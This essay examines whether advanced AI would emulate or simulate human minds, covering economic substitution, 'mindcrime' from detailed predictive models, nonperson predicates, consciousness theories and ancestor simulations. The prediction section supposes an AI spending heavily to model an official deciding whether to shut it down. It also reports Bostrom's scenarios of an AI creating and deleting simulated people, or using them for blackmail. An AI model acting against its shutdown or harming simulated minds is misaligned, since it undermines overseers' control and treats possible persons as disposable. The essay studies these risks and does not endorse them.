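In some kinds of work, adding a human to an AI already makes the results worse. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a human and an AI playing chess together beat a human playing alone but lose to the AI playing alone. Doctors who combine their judgement with an AI's often diagnose patients less accurately than the AI does alone. These are narrow tasks with clear right answers, and the evidence is about living people rather than emulations. Emulating the doctors and running them faster would save time but wouldn't improve their judgement.

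Advice might seem a more promising reason to emulate people, because a person may notice something that an AI has missed. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI that wanted varied opinions could design minds that differed from one another far more than humans do and used less energy. Emulations might offer even less variety if the AI saved on scanning by making many copies of a few people. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, an early version of his scenario, conceded that a large family of copies might do badly at creative work because they would all think alike.

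An AI might also emulate people to trade with them. By the law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky (2024) illustrates this with two imaginary countries in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania takes 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. If Freedonia instead trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, each country ends up with the same food, but Freedonia works for 25 hours and Sylvania for 45.

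Yudkowsky objects that the law of comparative advantage assumes both workforces will continue to exist. It did not protect horses once cars arrived, because a horse's work was no longer always worth the price of its hay. The objection applies with more force to emulations than to living people. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* suggests that humans will keep a place in the economy because they are short of time while AIs are short of computing power. But emulations would need computing power too. Suppose Freedonia is a purpose-built AI, Sylvania is a group of emulated people, and both run on the AI's computers. With trade, they use 70 hours of computer time in total. The AI could make everything for both in 52 hours, and if it switched the emulations off, it would need only 26 hours to supply itself.

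In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, Soares and Yudkowsky make the more drastic argument that a capable AI could get more use out of our matter and energy by rearranging us into something more efficient. If the AI wanted a trading partner, it could take a person apart and build a better one, or build a machine that did the same work for nothing in return. Doing this to a living person would take extraordinary control over matter, but the AI could replace an emulation just by loading another program onto the same chips.

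An AI might also emulate humans for company. The number of horses fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910, though people who loved horses kept some of them. Yudkowsky and Soares think the number would have fallen even further if people could have bought artificial horses that were cheaper, more affectionate and more fun to ride. An AI that wanted someone to talk to could likewise design companions to its own taste. Or it might not want company at all. Bostrom says that members of a social species may feel loyalty to their group or worry about their reputation, but that an artificial mind need not care about such things even slightly. AIs trained on human writing might pick up some of these feelings, but a general wish for company still wouldn't give them a reason to prefer a copied human to a designed companion.

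### If copying is easier than designing

One reply uses Hanson's point that engineers could copy a mind without understanding it, and so might do this long before anyone can design one as good. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) treats the same idea as an important hypothesis.

This is a good reason why humans might have built emulations before AI. It gives an AI much less reason to build them, because the AI is already a capable mind, not copied from a brain, and can run more copies of itself. AI has also arrived first, and Schons thinks the first human emulation is probably decades away.

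A better reply is that early AIs may be worse than humans at some jobs. Hanson argues in his blog post *Why Age of Em Will Happen* that emulations could keep many of those jobs for a long time. He thinks an old technology lasts longer when the tasks are varied and both the old and new technologies come in many forms. Asphalt has replaced gravel for nearly all road traffic, for example, but people still walk, wear wool and build with wood. Mental work is extremely varied. Living humans can't leave their biological hardware, but emulations would run on the same computers as AI and would have to compete only on software. Hanson expects brain software to stay competitive because it is so well integrated. Ordinary software consists of separate modules, which makes it quicker to build but also quicker to decay. He estimated an 80% chance that his book would be a useful guide to a real period of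 history, and he thought it would still be relevant if emulations earned only a tenth of the world's income.

Hanson accepted that emulations could lose their jobs quickly if one team found a few key insights and suddenly built a system better than everything else at nearly all mental tasks, but he called that forecast "pretty crazy". Several companies have since built general systems that get better at many kinds of work at once, an outcome somewhere between that forecast and his own. Such systems leave fewer gaps for an older technology than a collection of specialised tools would, so his argument from variety is weaker now.

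An AI that lacked some human skill could also hire a living person, which would be simpler than emulating one. An engineer, for example, can already do her job without anyone having to dissect her brain. If the AI couldn't write a program to do that job, it would probably also struggle to work out the rules for emulating her, unless human scientists had already found them. Emulation would make sense for such an AI mainly if it needed far more of her time than she had and somebody else had already done most of the neuroscience.

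### How soon emulations would become obsolete

*Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* opens with one contributor's prediction that emulations would go out of date almost as soon as they existed, because they would be so easy to alter. Engineers could make any simulated neuron fire whenever they liked, or change its receptors so that the emulation enjoyed different things. They could run billions of such experiments and soon learn how to design something better. Employers would want workers that concentrated harder and had direct high-speed links to other software, and would prefer ones that weren't persons, to avoid owing them moral or legal duties. Emulations that controlled their own make-up might also choose to improve themselves, and after enough of these changes, whoever made them, the software would no longer be an emulation of anybody.

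Hanson assumed nearly the opposite. In *The Age of Em*, complex brains remain so poorly understood that nobody can usefully reorganise an em beyond a limited set of tweaks. That assumption is reasonable if human scientists do the research, but much less so if a superintelligence does. In another post, *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson argued that the economy would double at least five times during the em era, giving the ems at least five subjective centuries of cultural change. But if the economy doubled every month or so, as he expected, five doublings would take less than a calendar year, so the era could still be short for everyone else.

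If the contributor is right, faithful emulations would disappear, but minds descended from human brains might not. Suppose an employer deletes the engineer's memories of home and removes her capacity for boredom. She is no longer an accurate copy of anyone, but she may still have experiences. The claim that emulations will become obsolete is therefore less reassuring than it seems to anyone worried about how many such minds will exist and how their owners will treat them.

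### When resources are plentiful

Even if emulation is inefficient, a superintelligence with a star's worth of energy could run emulations using a negligible share of it, but it would still need a reason to do so. Yudkowsky considers a similar argument, that the solar system is so large that AIs will leave the Earth its sunlight. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The same share of the $170 billion owned by the French businessman Bernard Arnault is about $77, and he won't necessarily send you $77 just because he can afford to. Even if Arnault spent his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out before he had paid for three billion things, and there are far more than three billion things he could pay for, so he probably wouldn't pay for any particular one.

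Once an AI has a reason to emulate someone, though, being able to do so with few resources matters a great deal. Suppose better hardware cut the resources needed for both of the paperclip maker's options by a factor of a thousand. Emulating the engineer would then use resources that could have made 50 paperclips, and running the program would use enough for 1, so her slightly better layout would easily make up the difference. As computing becomes more plentiful, the choice depends less on how much of it emulations need and more on whether they do anything better than every substitute. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence could always design something better than the engineer. That is plausible for factory layouts, since the quality of a layout doesn't depend on whether a human drew it.

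### Goals that name a person

According to Sandberg, brain emulation makes sense when nobody can find another way to make AI, or when someone wants to copy existing brains for their properties or their individuality. If an AI's final goal is that this particular engineer should go on living, every substitute, even a better engineer, has a V of zero, and the AI only has to decide whether keeping her alive is worth the resources. It might keep her alive in her body instead, but if she is dying or has asked to be uploaded, emulation may be the only way.

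Emulation makes sense only for a quite specific goal. An AI that merely liked human minds could breed or design humans that suited it better, just as someone who loved symmetry would clone the most symmetrical person.

An AI could acquire a suitably specific goal in several ways. Its makers might give it one, deliberately or by accident. If engineers made the AI by enhancing an emulation, it might inherit that person's love for particular people, though Bostrom warns that the process could easily corrupt the original goals. He also describes how an agent might change its own goals to win trust. Others may refuse to deal with an AI that could break its word, so it might make keeping its promises a final goal and let them verify the change. An AI that was still weak could promise to upload the people who helped it, and it would still want to keep that promise after it became powerful and no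 longer needed their help.

For an AI with no such goal, emulation would be an odd means to its ends, and anyone who predicts it should be able to name a service that no substitute provides more efficiently. The substitution argument doesn't show how many AIs will have goals about particular people. It is also weakest when the service is predicting what a particular human will do. A program can sort a list without copying how people do it, but a program that predicts the engineer has to predict her mistakes too, so it must model some of the quirks that make her brain a poor design to copy.

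## Predicting people with models detailed enough to be people

Almost any AI that acts in the world has to predict people, because people can switch it off, compete with it for resources or agree to help it. If an AI with no interest in humans ever had a good reason to run a human mind, it would probably be to make these predictions. Even small tasks can involve predicting people. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an article on a website where Yudkowsky and others explained AI safety problems, gives the example of reading a toaster oven's instructions, which is easier for a reader who can tell what the writer meant. An AI designed to serve people may need to model them in more detail than an indifferent one does. Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* observes that much safety research tries to have an AI learn a model of what people value, and gives reasons to be cautious about such designs.

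Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes an AI that creates trillions of conscious simulated humans to learn about psychology. It tests how they respond to various stimuli and destroys them when it has learned enough, much as scientists kill laboratory rats after an experiment. Bostrom calls this kind of moral harm inside a computation "mindcrime". People who watched only the AI's outward behaviour might never notice it. *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's summary of the chapter for an online reading group, lists two other motives that Bostrom mentions. An AI might threaten simulated people to blackmail someone who cares about them, or create them so that outsiders can't be sure whether they are simulated themselves. Both of these motives require someone to manipulate, but an AI that wanted only to make predictions could commit mindcrime with no one else involved.

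### Why accuracy might require detail

In his 2008 blog post *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky compared predicting people to predicting planets. Early astronomers used systems of circles that looked little like the real solar system. Later ones worked out where Neptune must be from small irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. To do this, they ran a simulation on paper, calculating moment by moment where a simplified Uranus and the other known planets would be. Yudkowsky suspects that the most accurate models of people would also be simulations. A model that predicts everything he says has to predict his answer if someone asked whether he was conscious, and it might get this right by going through much the same process that he does.

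Only some accurate predictions require a detailed model. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without following a single molecule. Similarly, a shop can predict how many umbrellas it will sell without modeling each customer, but predicting what one person will say in an argument she has never had before requires modeling her in detail.

Suppose an AI wants to know whether a particular official will approve a new power station. It has her speeches, her emails and her past decisions, but many slightly different brains could have produced those records. With unlimited computing, the AI could consider every possible brain *b*, work out how probable each one is given the records, and run them all. The probability that she approves is then

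P(approves | records) = Σ P(approves | *b*) × P(*b* | records)

where the sum covers every possible brain. This is close to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have generated the data and gives shorter programs more weight. No real computer can carry it out, but engineers use a practical relative, the particle filter, to track things like a robot's position. A particle filter runs thousands of guesses forward, discards those that fit the latest readings badly and makes copies of those that fit well. If each guess were a detailed model of a person, every new reading would end some people's lives and duplicate others.

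If the AI is unsure about only 100 yes-or-no facts about the official's brain, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible versions of her, which is too many to run one by one. An efficient predictor would work with probabilities directly, which lets it cover a vast number of possible brains without running any of them. Suppose there is a 30% chance that she slept badly, and she rejects 60% of proposals after a bad night and 20% after a good one. The chance of rejection is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 32%.

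Arbital suggests that an AI advanced enough to model human intelligence in detail would usually also be advanced enough to avoid simulating whole people by brute force. But with infinite computing power, the best models of humans would almost certainly involve simulating many versions of them, and nobody knows how much computing power a superintelligence would need before it started doing this. Even with an exact copy of the official's brain, the AI would have to run her through many possible mornings to get a probability, because her decision may depend on tomorrow's news or on who speaks first at the meeting.

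### What ten points of accuracy are worth

Suppose the official will accept only one of two offers, and the AI can make only one. If it picks the right offer it gains a stake S, and otherwise nothing. The AI picks correctly 80% of the time with a surrogate model of her and 90% of the time with an emulation, but the emulation uses extra resources worth D. Its expected gain is 0.8S with the surrogate and 0.9S − D with the emulation. The emulation is the better choice when 0.1S exceeds D, so the stake must be more than ten times the extra cost. The table assumes that the emulation costs $5 million more. All these figures are invented.

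| Stake | Expected gain with surrogate | Expected gain with emulation |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $8 million | $4 million |
| $50 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| $200 million | $160 million | $175 million |

The break-even stake is the extra cost divided by the gain in accuracy, so it rises quickly as surrogates improve. If the AI could spend $1 million of the $5 million on a better surrogate that was right 88% of the time, the emulation would add only two percentage points of accuracy for the other $4 million and would be worth running only for stakes above $200 million.

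The AI could also make the prediction unnecessary. Suppose it could give up 5% of the stake to improve one of the offers enough that the official would accept it whatever her preferences were. It would keep the other 95%, which is more than it could expect from an emulation that was right 90% of the time, even if the emulation used no resources. Human negotiators routinely improve their offers this way when they can't tell what the other side will accept.

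Emulation looks most worthwhile when a single decision matters enormously and the AI has no other way to avoid the uncertainty. If the official were deciding whether to shut the AI down, nearly everything it could ever achieve might be at stake, and ten points of accuracy would then justify almost any amount of computing. But this is a reason to emulate only a few powerful people, not everybody, and perhaps only for the short time they still have power over the AI.

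### Scanning the official

With known methods, the AI would have to kill the official to emulate her, because a detailed enough scan destroys the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues note that brain scanners used on living people, such as fMRI and EEG, can't pick out individual neurons or single spikes of activity. Even if the scan captured everything, the AI would learn what the official would have decided, but someone else would now be making the decision. Her death might also change her colleagues' minds about the power station, or about the AI.

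An AI could get around this limit on predicting living people in several ways. It could scan people who had died or volunteered, learn how human brains work in general, and use that knowledge to build better surrogates of the living. It might invent a harmless scanner, like the nanobots Kurzweil expects. Or the official might already be an upload, in which case anyone with a copy of her file could run it to see what she would do. Prediction is therefore a poor reason to create the first uploads, but it could become a good reason to copy existing ones.

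A perfect copy would still become less useful with time. Under the definitions that Zanichelli and colleagues use, a model has to match the original's outputs when both start in the same state and receive the same inputs. The official and her emulation would have the same past up to the scan but different experiences afterwards. If she reads a worrying report on Thursday and the emulation doesn't, it will predict what she would do if she hadn't read it. The AI could show the emulation the same report only if it knew that she had read it, and it would also have to know about her conversations, meals and poor sleep.

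To continue the invented example, suppose the emulation starts at 90% accuracy and loses one percentage point a week, while new emails and speeches keep the surrogate at 80%. After ten weeks the emulation has no advantage. To predict an official over a whole career, an AI would need to scan her repeatedly, which is impossible if the first scan destroys her brain.

### People who are not copies of anyone

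These limits make it less likely that an AI would emulate the people it wants to predict. Its predictions could still involve mindcrime, because a model can be a person without being an accurate copy of one. An introductory page on Arbital uses the example of a man called Fred. A model with some of Fred's memories wrong and a slightly different temper would plainly not be Fred, but it could still be a person. If Fred may be unhappy, the AI might consider thousands or millions of hypotheses about unhappy versions of him, and delete each one when new evidence counts against it.

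According to Yudkowsky, nobody knows that leaving many details of a model vague prevents it from being conscious, though this "would be very convenient if it were true". A part of the model that stands for a range of possibilities is still a working part of a program and affects the other parts. A model could treat the official's digestion and childhood as rough probabilities while computing her fear of losing her job in great detail.

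People predict one another all day, and novelists do it at length, without creating anyone as far as we know. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post noted that authors are advised to be cruel to their characters, and guessed that this is harmless because imagined people aren't very detailed. The human cases are decent evidence that moderately good prediction doesn't require a second person, but weak evidence about a system that can hold far more detail in mind than any novelist. Bostrom and Shulman make a similar distinction about digital actors in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023). They would allow a contented digital mind to play a character in pain, as human actors do, but not if it used a form of "method acting" that created a separate character inside it who really suffered.

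Because surrogates need fewer resources than emulations, an AI could run far more of them. A thousand versions of each of eight billion people would be eight trillion models. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience as running it once, so even identical models would add to the total. If detailed surrogates can be conscious, an AI that finds emulation too wasteful might therefore do more harm than one that emulates a few officials. Arbital calls this a possible disaster "orders of magnitude larger than the Holocaust", though not the worst possible outcome, since humanity's future would survive it.

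How bad it is to delete a model also depends on whether the deletion kills someone. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an exact copy of a mind might be a new person or just another instance of the old one. If the official's emulation is deleted after running for an hour, perhaps nobody has died and she has only lost an hour she would never have remembered. That is harder to believe of a copy that has run for a year, and it doesn't apply to a conscious surrogate that never matched anyone, since no other instance of that person exists.

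### Tests for what is not a person

Yudkowsky's proposed solution is a nonperson predicate, a test that an AI would apply to a program before running it. The test has two possible answers, "definitely not a person" and "don't know". It may answer "don't know" about any number of harmless programs, but it must never clear a program that contains a person. If Π is the set of programs that would create a person when run, the test S has to satisfy

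S(π) = "definitely not a person" ⇒ π ∉ Π

for every program π. A test that always answers "don't know" satisfies this condition and is useless. A useful one has to clear some models of humans that are good enough for the AI's work. The AI could also have several such tests, and any one of them could clear a program. Yudkowsky hoped that a quick test would clear the great majority of models, such as those of weather or bridges, and that the AI would need subtler tests only for its models of people.

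If a hypothesis about the official passes no test, the AI doesn't have to treat it as false. Commenters on the post suggested that the AI could still reason about the hypothesis in general terms, without running it, if that reasoning passed a test.

The easiest test to imagine is a limit on a program's memory and running time. Bostrom and Shulman think that significant consciousness requires significant computation and complexity. If so, the test could safely clear tiny programs such as the 32% calculation. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that many theories of consciousness, read literally, imply that extremely simple systems are conscious to some degree, though they add that those theories or readings may be wrong. Nobody knows where to set the limit, and an accurate model of the official might well exceed any limit low enough to be safe.

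Knowing a program's subject isn't enough to rule out that it contains a person, either. Even a model of gravity could run a person, because a large enough arrangement of moving bodies could act as a computer. Arbital points out that the same is true of any class of programs flexible enough to carry out every possible computation.

An AI trying hard to predict people would also tend to exploit any flaw in the test. Suppose the test detects most conscious programs but misses a few odd kinds, and the AI searches for the most accurate model of the official that passes. Since the most accurate models may be conscious, the one it finds is unusually likely to be one of the odd kinds, or an ordinary conscious program in a form the test doesn't detect. A test that worked well on programs picked at random could therefore fail badly on the programs this search finds.

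Bogdan Butnaru, a commenter on the Arbital article, noticed that the test might itself create people. A test that ran a program and asked whether it felt conscious could obviously create a person, but a subtler analysis might also do so as one of its steps. The AI would need to check the test before using it, and couldn't use the same test for that. A limit on memory and time avoids this problem because the AI can enforce it without understanding what the program does. A test that can recognize when a good model of a human isn't a person may not be so simple.

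Arbital also suggests ways to manage without such a test. Engineers might build an AI that doesn't model minds in detail and give it only tasks that don't require such models. If an AI had to risk creating people, it could store their files instead of deleting them and try to make sure they were happy. Both approaches would reduce the harm, but the first restricts what the AI can do, and the second requires somebody to recognise happiness in a program before settling whether it can feel anything. All these measures, including the test, depend on the AI or its developer caring about the problem.

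### Could an AI recognise mindcrime without committing it?

Leaving the AI to work out which programs are conscious might fail, according to a reply under Yudkowsky's 2008 post. To do this without creating anyone, the AI would have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious. If it tried to predict what wise humans would conclude after a thousand years of thought, it might simulate the humans thinking.

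Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, challenged this in the comments on Arbital. He asked Yudkowsky to consider the first AI that could predict his answers to questions of the form "Might X constitute mindcrime?" well enough to mark most useful computations as definitely harmless and all mindcrime as possibly harmful. Christiano found it implausible that such a system would itself do serious moral harm. If it didn't, the AI could use its predictions as a guide from then on.

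The reply was that this task might be nearly as hard as building a fully friendly AI, and that a system trained by brute force to answer such questions might simulate "trillions of Eliezer-models" in the process. A further comment proposed giving the AI preferences about how it thinks. With even a crude understanding of Yudkowsky, it would know that he would object to an exact simulation of himself, or at least want it to ask someone first. An AI that could defeat humanity but couldn't work this out would be catastrophic for other reasons.

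Yudkowsky answered that a crude understanding of what counts as a person would have the same problem as a flawed test. It would rule out the obvious cases, and the search for accurate models would then tend to find the ones it missed. Christiano replied that the AI shouldn't be searching for loopholes. It should choose its thoughts as it chooses its actions, by asking what it ought to do, and it could use the same abilities for both. It would also know why it was running a program, and a reason like "to predict what a person will do" would be a warning sign. In doubtful cases it could ask or abstain, as long as it didn't lose too much by doing so. Yudkowsky agreed with the aim but asked which abilities the AI would acquire, and in what order, without creating people on the way. He thought an AI could read a great deal of his writing and still be confused about how to apply it to computer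 programs.

Events since then favour Christiano on the obvious cases. Language models can already discuss examples of mindcrime sensibly and would flag an exact simulation of a suffering man. According to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), current AI systems matter morally only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems meet the theories' requirements in some non-obvious way. So an AI can probably learn to recognise crude mindcrime without committing it. The difficult cases are still open, because an AI needs some account of what makes a program conscious to recognise a conscious model hidden in an unfamiliar program, and there is no agreed account for it to learn.

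*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* counts digital minds by traits that outsiders can observe, because it is easier to tell which systems seem to matter than which really do. This is sensible for chatbots and robots, but it would miss a model of an official inside an AI's planning process, because nobody would ever see it.

### Whether a surrogate or an emulation could feel anything

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in a system. Pain, for example, might be the state that injury causes and that makes the sufferer want to escape. If that is correct, chips can play that role as well as neurons can. Bostrom and Shulman take this view and conclude that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious.

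Under functionalism, the answer for surrogates depends on how they work internally. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that held a conversation by looking up its replies in an impossibly large table. It would behave like a person, but nothing inside it would function as a memory or a fear. A surrogate that forecasts the official's vote from her past votes is similar in this respect. One that represents her fears and memories and uses them to reach a decision is closer to an emulation, even if it has no simulated neurons.

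Bostrom and Shulman think the truth about consciousness probably lies in the direction of theories such as global workspace theory or higher-order thought theory. According to global workspace theory, a mind is conscious of information that it makes available to many of its parts at once. On higher-order thought theory, it must also represent its own mental states. To predict what the official would say about her own feelings, a surrogate might need to represent how she sees herself. A nonperson predicate would have to resolve questions such as whether the surrogate would then have a view of itself or only contain a description of hers.

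On the biological view, consciousness depends on what living brains physically do, and a program that describes those processes doesn't carry them out. John Searle remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. On his view, the official's emulation could match her behaviour perfectly and feel nothing, and a surrogate would have even less claim to experience. Bostrom and Shulman cite Searle's 1980 paper as an example of a view they reject. Every being we confidently call conscious is alive, which gives the biological view some support.

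Chalmers has the best-known argument against the view that consciousness requires biological neurons. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person would still behave normally and say they felt fine, so their consciousness would have to either vanish suddenly at some chip or fade without their noticing. Chalmers finds both implausible. A defender of the biological view can reply that a chip inside a living brain exchanges real electrical signals with its neighbours, while an emulation on an ordinary computer only calculates what those signals would be. So the argument makes it harder to claim that consciousness requires neurons, but it doesn't prove that software is enough.

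Most of the specialists Caviola and Saad surveyed thought that computers could in principle have experiences. If they are right, an emulation is more likely to be conscious than a surrogate, because it keeps whatever features of the brain's organisation matter for consciousness, which a surrogate may leave out. An AI that wanted to avoid mindcrime would then have good reason to prefer surrogates, and simple ones where possible.

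Consciousness may not be the only thing that matters. A commenter on Arbital complained that the article switches between "sentient", which covers at least all mammals, and "sapient", which means something closer to intelligent and would cover the AI itself. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that an AI without any feelings could in principle be a person in the sense the philosopher John Rawls used in his political theory. It would need a sense of justice and a conception of what is worth pursuing in life. The paper doesn't claim that any present AI qualifies. A program that only forecasts the official's vote would not count as a person on this account, but an emulation of her might, even if Searle is right, because it would presumably argue about fairness and make its own plans whether or not it felt anything.

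## Ancestor simulations, other civilisations and human judgement as reasons to run minds

An AI might also run human minds because it is curious about the past or about how civilisations on other planets behave, or because it needs to know what people would want if they had much longer to think.

The best-known argument about simulating the past comes from Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* He discussed ancestor simulations, meaning simulations of past people detailed enough for them to be conscious. He estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could run the entire mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second. Even if each brain took a thousand times more computing than he allowed, the computer would finish in a fraction of a second.

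Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is very probably true: almost all civilisations at our level die out before they can run ancestor simulations, almost none of the survivors want to run them, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is living in one. The second alternative is close to the view that a powerful AI wouldn't bother to emulate a human brain.

Bostrom suggested several reasons why an advanced civilisation might not run ancestor simulations. Beings far more intelligent than us might learn almost nothing from them. They might also consider entertainment an inefficient source of pleasure compared with stimulating their reward centres directly. Or they might ban the simulations because of the suffering inside them, though he wasn't sure that creating a human race would be wrong. But the second alternative is true only if nearly every advanced civilisation lacks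 anyone with the interest, resources and freedom to run such simulations.

### How much a rare interest can matter

Chalmers's *Online Appendices for Reality+* reconstructs the reasoning behind Bostrom's formula. Let H be the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes advanced enough to run ancestor simulations. Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations that reach that stage, f_I the fraction of those that are interested in running the simulations, and N the average number that each interested civilisation runs. If every simulation contains a whole history, there are f_P f_I N H simulated people for every H original ones. H cancels, and the fraction of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is

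f_sim = f_P f_I N / (f_P f_I N + 1)

The table gives the result for three invented values of f_I, assuming that one civilisation in ten survives (f_P = 0.1) and that each interested civilisation runs a billion simulations.

| Share of advanced civilisations interested (f_I) | Simulations per civilisation, on average | f_sim |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 100 | 0.99 |
| One in 100 million | 1 | 0.50 |
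| One in 10 billion | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the first row, only one civilisation in ten million runs any simulations, but about 99% of people with human-type experiences live in simulations. A goal can therefore be very rare among AIs and still account for most of the human minds that anyone runs. Even if a typical AI has no use for such minds, there could still be many of them. We can also infer little from a large f_sim about the first powerful AI that humans build. If the one-in-a-million figure applied to that AI, it would almost certainly run no ancestor simulations.

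The result depends heavily on N, which nobody knows. Chalmers also points out that many simulations would probably cover much less than a whole history. He thinks such errors might change the figures by a couple of orders of magnitude, which the argument can survive if it starts with enough margin. The example in the first row doesn't have enough, because f_sim would fall from 0.99 to 0.50 if the average simulation held a hundredth as many people as a real history. Bostrom's formula also leaves out robots with humanlike experiences in the unsimulated world, who would lower the fraction, and humanlike people in simulations of invented worlds, who would raise it.

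Most of these simulated people would not be uploads, because nobody scanned the brains of the dead. Chalmers (2024) notes in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* that a simulation needs only humanlike people, each a way that a human being might have been. An AI could therefore fill a simulated Rome without killing or scanning anyone. But because its inhabitants wouldn't be copies of the real Romans, the AI couldn't watch the simulation to find out what Julius Caesar said to his wife on a particular evening. It could run many possible Romes that fitted the surviving records and count how often something happened, but a statistical model might do just as well for questions about harvests or taxes.

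### Why anyone would simulate a whole world

In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), a philosopher who studies animal minds, doubts that people, or "ChatGPT-11 or whoever", would have a good enough reason to run ancestor simulations in large numbers. A research project could usually make do with simulating a small place for a short time. Running a world with as much pain as ours for recreation would be rather sadistic. The machines in *The Matrix* keep humans as a power supply, but this makes no sense as engineering, because the machines would have to put chemical energy into the humans to get electricity out.

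He also objects to the reply that we can't know what simulators might want. The simulation argument is supposed to rest on our ordinary understanding of science and of what intelligent agents do, and he thinks its defenders lose much of that support each time they give this reply.

Chalmers argues that simulators would have the reasons people already have for running simulations, such as science, engineering and prediction. If simulating universes took few resources, scientists could learn a great deal by running many with different laws of physics. In *The Singularity*, a reply to commentators on his 2010 article, Chalmers expected superintelligent beings to run millions of universes at once, unobserved, and collect the statistics at the end. Such an AI might create people only as by-products of a physics experiment, without being interested in them. Chalmers concedes that ethics, the resources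 required or lack of interest could still deter simulators.

The AI could often save resources by leaving the people out. Chalmers describes a bowl of ice that melts while nobody is looking. A simulator needs only a simple model to work out the water's temperature the next day, but it needs a more detailed one if somebody watches the ice or films it for later analysis. An AI studying galaxies could treat inhabited planets even more crudely. It would need to simulate their inhabitants only if they affected the result, for instance by building something large enough to dim a star.

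Leaving most people out of a simulation is harder when it depicts modern life. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a simulation of a single city, whose residents vanish when they leave and come back with false memories of their travels. Chalmers asks where a New Yorker's detailed memories of San Francisco, or the other half of a video call to California, would come from unless those places and people were simulated too. Schwitzgebel replies in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* that a simulated planet, with its many more people and events, may not be simpler than a simulated city. Both are discussing simulations that convince the people inside. An AI that only wanted to know how a crowd leaves a burning theatre could start the simulation five minutes before the fire and leave gaps in people's memories, as long as the gaps didn't change how they ran.

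Chalmers and Godfrey-Smith also disagree about the odds. Chalmers proposes that even a sceptic should give at least a 10% chance that conscious humanlike simulations are possible, and another 10% that somebody would create them in large numbers. If the two are independent, there is a 1% chance that most humanlike beings are simulated. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios*, accepts the first 10% but rejects the second. He thinks it extremely unlikely that anyone would simulate billions of people in enough detail to include all their hot showers and skateboard crashes: "Not 10% or 1% unlikely." He also argues that feasibility and motive are connected, because a harder project needs a more committed simulator.

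Godfrey-Smith's case is incomplete if it rests on motive alone. In the worked example, simulated people are a minority only if fewer than one advanced civilisation in 100 million is interested in running them, and he can't rule out that a few very strange AIs want simulated people for their own sake. His doubts about hardware are a stronger objection to the simulation argument. He leans towards the biological view of consciousness and suspects that the brain's large-scale electrical rhythms matter. If so, running conscious minds would require special machinery and far more resources, and N might be a thousand instead of a billion. With one civilisation in a million interested, f_sim would then be about one in ten thousand.

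### Reasons to avoid creating conscious people

Even an AI that wanted to simulate people might not want them to be conscious. In *Précis of Reality+*, Chalmers calls anything that would prevent simulated humanlike beings from greatly outnumbering unsimulated ones a "sim blocker". Bostrom's first two alternatives are sim blockers, and Chalmers adds others, including the possibility that simulators will avoid creating conscious people.

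In his book *Reality+*, Chalmers imagines an intelligence agency that wants to know how people react to torture and tries it on simulated humans with complete simulated brains. He says this is morally horrific if the victims are conscious but may be acceptable if they aren't. Cosmologists already simulate galaxies without asking an ethics board, and Chalmers thinks simulating plant life would raise few new ethical problems, but simulating minds would raise serious ones. Because he thinks accurate brain simulations would be conscious, he holds that simulated humans would matter as much as ordinary ones, and that it would be wrong to kill five of them to save one of us.

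An AI might try to avoid the problem by removing simulated people's capacity to suffer, but Chalmers argues this wouldn't be enough. He describes conscious beings who never feel pleasure or pain but still have thoughts, perceptions and projects, and calls them philosophical Vulcans, after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one just to save an hour on the way to work. If he is right, an AI that deleted simulated people who felt no pain after each experiment would still be doing something seriously wrong. Someone who thinks only pleasure and suffering matter would disagree.

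These reasons restrain only AIs that care about morality or that someone else can make comply. Suppose nine in ten of the interested civilisations in the worked example refuse to create conscious people. The average number of simulations per civilisation falls from 100 to 10, and f_sim falls from 0.99 to 0.91. The remaining simulators don't share the moral objection, so moral restraint might slightly reduce the share of people who are simulated while making their average treatment worse. Restraint would do more good if the civilisations that refuse could also stop the others.

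### Modelling other civilisations

An AI might need to predict civilisations it has never met, just as it needs to predict the people around it. Arbital gives three reasons why it might consider such civilisations in detail, one of which is that there may be undetected aliens nearby. The universe is so large and old that the absence of any sign of aliens is puzzling, and one possible explanation is that they are hiding.

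Another reason is that the AI might suspect that it is in a simulation. It could suspect this without doubting that the Earth exists, since it only has to consider that its own program and inputs might not be where they appear to be. To estimate who would be running it and why, it would have to think about which civilisations build simulations.

The third reason comes from decision theories in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding for all its copies at once. If aliens are simulating the AI, its decision also determines what the simulated copy does. An AI that cares about the consequences therefore has reason to work out who the aliens are and how they would respond.

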